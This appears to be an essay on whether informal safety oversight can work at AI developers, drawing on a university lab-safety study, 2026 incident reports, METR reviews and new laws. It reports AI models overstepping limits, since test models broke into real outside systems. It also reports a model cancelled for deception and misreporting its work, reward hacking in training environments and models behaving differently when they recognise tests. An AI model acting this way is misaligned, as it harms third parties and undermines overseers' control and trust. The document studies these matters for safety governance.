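Suppose a policy requires teams to test powerful models in "suitably isolated" environments. An engineer needs to know what counts as suitable. A safety researcher could sit down with the team and agree that, on the day of each test, a named person must check that the environment cannot reach the internet before anyone starts. The team can follow this rule without calling an expert, and anyone can later see whether it did.

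Anthropic wrote stricter rules for its training environments in 2026. Its engineers were producing new environments faster than the company could check them, and some environments rewarded models for cheating. In April, Anthropic began a pause of about a month on all changes to the environments it used to train its main models. It introduced a specification that every environment had to meet, asked the builders to test and fix their environments, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. During the pause, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems.

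Asking the builders to do the repairs made sense, since they knew the environments best. But this is poor evidence that safety staff can gain cooperation without formal power, because the company stopped the work and made the review compulsory. A safety researcher relying only on goodwill would have struggled to get every team to stop for a month.

A specific test can also become the only thing anyone checks. A risk-management expert told Ren and colleagues that he tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary words. Eastern's sink sticker avoided this problem by listing only what was allowed. Staff can rarely list everything a chatbot may safely say, so they need to keep testing for harms that a list of banned terms would miss.

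### When nobody checked the internet connection

A wrong assumption about infrastructure can lead to real security breaches when everyone relies on it. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

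Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the test environments. Neither side knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. It began that review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the transcripts, which staff came across while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic also corrected its earlier account, which had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had also dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly to complete their task.

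The comparison with Eastern's drains is the author's own, and it is limited. Scientists there poured chemicals into sinks because they believed a system in the basement would purify the waste, and Anthropic ran its tests because it believed the environments were sealed. In both cases, people relied on equipment they could not see from where they worked. Careful work at the bench or the keyboard did not protect them, and they needed somebody to check the pipes or the connection.

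The causes were different, though. Eastern's mistake spread over decades as scientists moved between buildings, while Anthropic's came from a misunderstanding between two companies. Unlike acid poured down a drain, the models also contributed to the harm through their own behaviour. One of them stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Sealing the environment would have prevented these incidents, according to Anthropic, but it would not have corrected the models' reckless behaviour.

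Anthropic's accounts also don't show that better relationships would have exposed the open connection. Eastern's coordinators learned about the drains through a contact in the facilities department, and a safety researcher with a friend at the outside company might have asked who had last tested the isolation. But the friend might have shared the same false belief. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation, which should catch an open connection even if nobody asks about it.

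## Whether AI companies meet the conditions that informal oversight needs

Huising and Silbey's three conditions for the coordinators' way of working were credible outside inspection, unscheduled time and loose supervision. The rest of the evidence from Eastern suggests that officers also needed formal power to fall back on, people who would return a favour, and hazards that somebody could put right if someone didn't follow a rule. AI developers meet some of these conditions better than others.

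| Condition | What Eastern had | What an AI developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Visits from the EPA, the state and the city | An inspector the company cannot send away |
| Time and freedom to inquire | Coordinators with few fixed duties and bosses who left them alone | Safety staff with free hours between releases and access to other teams' work |
| Formal backing | Licences and written penalties | A standard that can stop a release |
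| People to build relations with | Technicians, students and PIs whom officers met repeatedly | People who decide what the models and agents do |
| Tolerable error | Mostly small hazards, such as a needle in the wrong bin | Hazards the company can notice and correct in time |

### What the law requires in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24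 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million.

California does not send inspectors under this law. A developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. The definition of a critical incident is also fairly narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may not count.

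Each company also writes its own framework, much as Eastern wrote its own penalties. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework contained nothing binding about models used inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the framework was necessary for flexibility. Eastern's coordinators needed flexibility too, but they did not write the regulations that the EPA enforced.

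The European Union's AI Act comes closer to real inspection. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

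These powers are stronger than anything California has, and a 3% fine would matter to a large developer. But the Commission had held them for only four months by early December 2026. Eastern's scientists took the EPA seriously because it had already inspected the campus, while an engineer in San Francisco has less reason to expect a visit from the Commission.

The California law may not last in its present form either. A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Partly for this reason, Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

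### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers have so far come mostly by invitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The study concerned AI agents the companies use internally. METR has since published several reviews of Anthropic.

The most relevant one deals with misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

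Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

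A laboratory that works only with salt water is safe even if nobody wears a lab coat, but its staff will need coats once they start using t-butyl lithium. If METR is right, Anthropic was in a similar position in July, so its low risk rating is little evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.

The inspection was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

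METR had much better access for its next two reviews, both dated 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is harder for readers to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and give its main conclusions.

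Anthropic let outsiders publish findings that embarrassed it, and the outsiders appear to have had some effect. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. But METR can't fine anyone or stop a training run. It also has more trouble than the EPA's inspectors did in judging when an organization has fallen short. The inspectors could compare a waste bottle with a regulation, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She adds that models may have learned to do well on the tests that companies report.

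Cotra's argument makes the redactions more serious. If the measurements were standard, a reader could accept METR's verdict as people accept an accountant's. But experts still disagree about what counts as evidence, so other researchers need to see the evidence to work out better standards.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Akinai (2026) reported on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six people got company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis. An evaluator who works in the building can ask an engineer what an odd result means and hear about things the formal report leaves out. The health physicists learned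 about their laboratories in the same way.

Amodei wants governments to make this compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside leading developers and require risk assessments and outside testing. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal governments could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

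David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests. The worry is reasonable when a company's chief executive drafts the rules, and large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. But a government that could block training could also block Anthropic's, so the plan would be an odd way to protect the company.

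A more detailed criticism predates the November plan. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

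A law could fix the problem of revocable authority, because Anthropic could not dismiss an evaluator the law required. It could also fund more staff. The social ties would be harder to address, since anyone who sits beside engineers for a year will get to know them, and much of the benefit of sitting there comes from knowing them. Eastern's health physicists were good at getting loose needles into proper containers, but they would have been the wrong people to certify to the EPA that Eastern had none.

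It would be safer to split the job between two groups. Embedded evaluators could learn how the company works and press it to fix problems. A second group, whose members have no friends at the company and move on after each review, could decide whether the company has met the standard. This group would need access to the evaluators' notes. Otherwise it would know as little about local practice as an inspector who visits once a year.

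### Time to ask questions between releases

Eastern's coordinators could spend weeks on the drains because no deadline required them to stop. OpenAI, by contrast, launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about two weeks later, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

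If a safety researcher needs six weeks to understand why a model sometimes ignores an instruction, and the company releases a new model every four weeks, the company will have replaced the model before the researcher finishes. Some findings stay useful for longer. If the researcher finds that a test environment has an open internet connection, that finding is useful for every later model that uses the environment.

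Companies can make time when they want to. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. Anthropic paused its training environments for a month and moved product engineers to safety work. But these companies made time after something had gone wrong, whereas Eastern's coordinators had it beforehand.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would help if safety staff could spend it on their own questions, but required paperwork could easily take up that time. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and the people who understand the risks well enough to write such a report are the people who might otherwise investigate them.

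Freedom to inquire also depends on who can refuse an inquiry. The responsible AI staff in earlier studies often joined projects late and lost their contacts in reorganisations. METR's team is better placed in one respect, because it can see nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessors can. The redactions limit what it can tell outsiders, which is a separate problem. It is much harder to find out whether an ordinary safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI can spend a fortnight on a hunch, because the companies publish far more about their models than about how their employees spend their working weeks. Mowshowitz judges Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)", but this is an outsider's impression and can't replace fieldwork.

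### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it properly reported what it had done.

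Goodwill could hardly have produced this result. An engineer might rerun a test for a safety researcher who once fixed the data pipeline, but a company would not cancel a flagship product to return a favour. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help and had planned to release it within weeks. Jain's team needed a standard the model could fail to meet and a company prepared to act on that failure.

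Using a penalty can also make people take later warnings more seriously. At the university that Basbug and colleagues studied, staff threatened to close laboratories but had never closed one for safety violations. An OpenAI engineer, by contrast, now knows that a bad result on these evaluations can stop a launch. That should make the engineer more willing to listen when a safety researcher privately raises the same problem a month earlier.

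One reason for caution is that OpenAI set the bar and can lower it. "Didn't quite meet" also suggests that somebody had to make a judgement, and the public accounts do not show whether Jain could have stopped the release if the chief executive had wanted it. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a clear standard that is easy to apply, but it is weak if the predecessor was deceptive. Cancelling a public release also does not by itself stop the company's own staff from using the model, although Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too.

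OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the company by weeks rather than years. This is encouraging because a company will use a standard more readily if failing it means only a delay. But the case does not show what OpenAI would do if no version of a model could pass.

### Who is at the bench when agents write the code?

The health physicists' methods depended on people who had habits, moods and memories of past favours. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic included the company's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei defended this as ordinary business.

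The university studies involved only people, so we can only infer what presence at the bench could achieve among agents. Favours probably would not work, because a safety researcher who cleans up after one agent gives the next no reason to cooperate. Sympathy about an annoying rule would not help either. But an agent has no tenure or grants to protect it from the safety office. A health physicist had to win over laboratories one at a time, while a safety researcher can correct thousands of agents at once by changing the instructions that all of a company's agents share. A mistake in those instructions would spread just as fast.

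Watching AI agents is easier in some ways than watching researchers, who hid their coffee cups when an inspector came. A company can keep a transcript of everything an agent does, but reading it all is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after finding the fourth break-in by its models, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. At a minute each, reading the flagged transcripts would have taken about 85 people a full year. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

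That is a reasonable check on whether the search worked, but it only covers cases that resemble the known ones. A health physicist, by contrast, could notice that a laboratory felt tense without having listed tension in advance. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is like the steelworkers who tidied up for visitors. The GPT-6.1 Astra result is a further problem because a safety researcher cannot rely on an agent's account of its own work if the agent reports it badly.

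People still write the agents' instructions, build the environments, choose what the agents may access and approve the code. Each piece of work may involve fewer people, so each relationship could matter more than it did at Eastern. Safety staff should find out who these people are, as the health physicists learned which technician really managed the waste.

But these people may not know the answer. A researcher at a fume hood could explain why the jar was there because she had put it there, but an engineer who has approved hundreds of changes by agents may not know why one of them opened a connection to the internet. Safety staff could ask engineers to pick a recent change each week and explain it without the agent's help. If engineers often can't, the company has lost much of the local knowledge that informal oversight depends on, even if engineers and safety staff get along well.

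### Hazards that nobody can correct afterwards

"Close to compliant" was a sensible standard for most of the problems Eastern's coordinators handled. A jar in the hood or a freezer in the corridor does little harm on most days, and a coordinator who finds it can have it moved. The coordinator also learns something about the laboratory from each small lapse.

That reasoning assumes that the first failure is survivable. Suppose a company runs 141,000 tests in which a model tries to break into computers, and seals 99.9% of them from the internet. The company is close to full compliance but has still left 141 tests open. A search of about that many runs found Anthropic's first three known break-ins, or roughly one per 47,000 runs. One misplaced needle per 47,000 would be an excellent record for a university, but those three break-ins affected three outside organisations.

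Even those incidents were partly correctable, because Anthropic could notify the victims and seal the environments. Nobody could correct the harm in that way after a model had helped someone release a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's August report treats irreversible threats separately from most reversible ones. For a model with hidden bad goals that affect all its behaviour, the company claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm. Its case therefore depends heavily on the claim that such a model is very unlikely to exist, and METR doubted that Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment.

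Officers also get little practice with rare hazards. Eastern's health physicists saw small spills often enough to know which ones mattered. A safety researcher who has let ten small departures from a containment rule pass without trouble has learned almost nothing about a disaster that happens once in ten thousand departures, but may well feel more confident. Mowshowitz summarizes part of Amodei's reply to Calvin as saying that the correct rate of error is not zero. This is sensible for the kind of matter Amodei was defending, such as a badly worded letter to Congress, but it would be a poor rule for deciding how often a dangerous model may reach the internet.

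Strict rules, the obvious alternative to informal oversight, also fail when nobody understands what happens locally. Anthropic's tests were already supposed to run without internet access, but nobody had checked the connection. The August report also disclosed that for eleven months the company had overlooked a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. More written policy would probably not have helped the company find the gap sooner, but talking to the engineer who last changed the classifier might have.

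So the choice between strict rules and informal work depends partly on the hazard. Safety staff should have no discretion to overlook the few failures that a company could not undo, such as a dangerous model reaching the internet, and somebody outside the team should test the barrier against them before each run. Informal work still helps staff learn where that barrier might fail. An engineer who expects a reprimand may not admit that a filter was off last week, so the company should thank an engineer who does admit it, but still stop the run.
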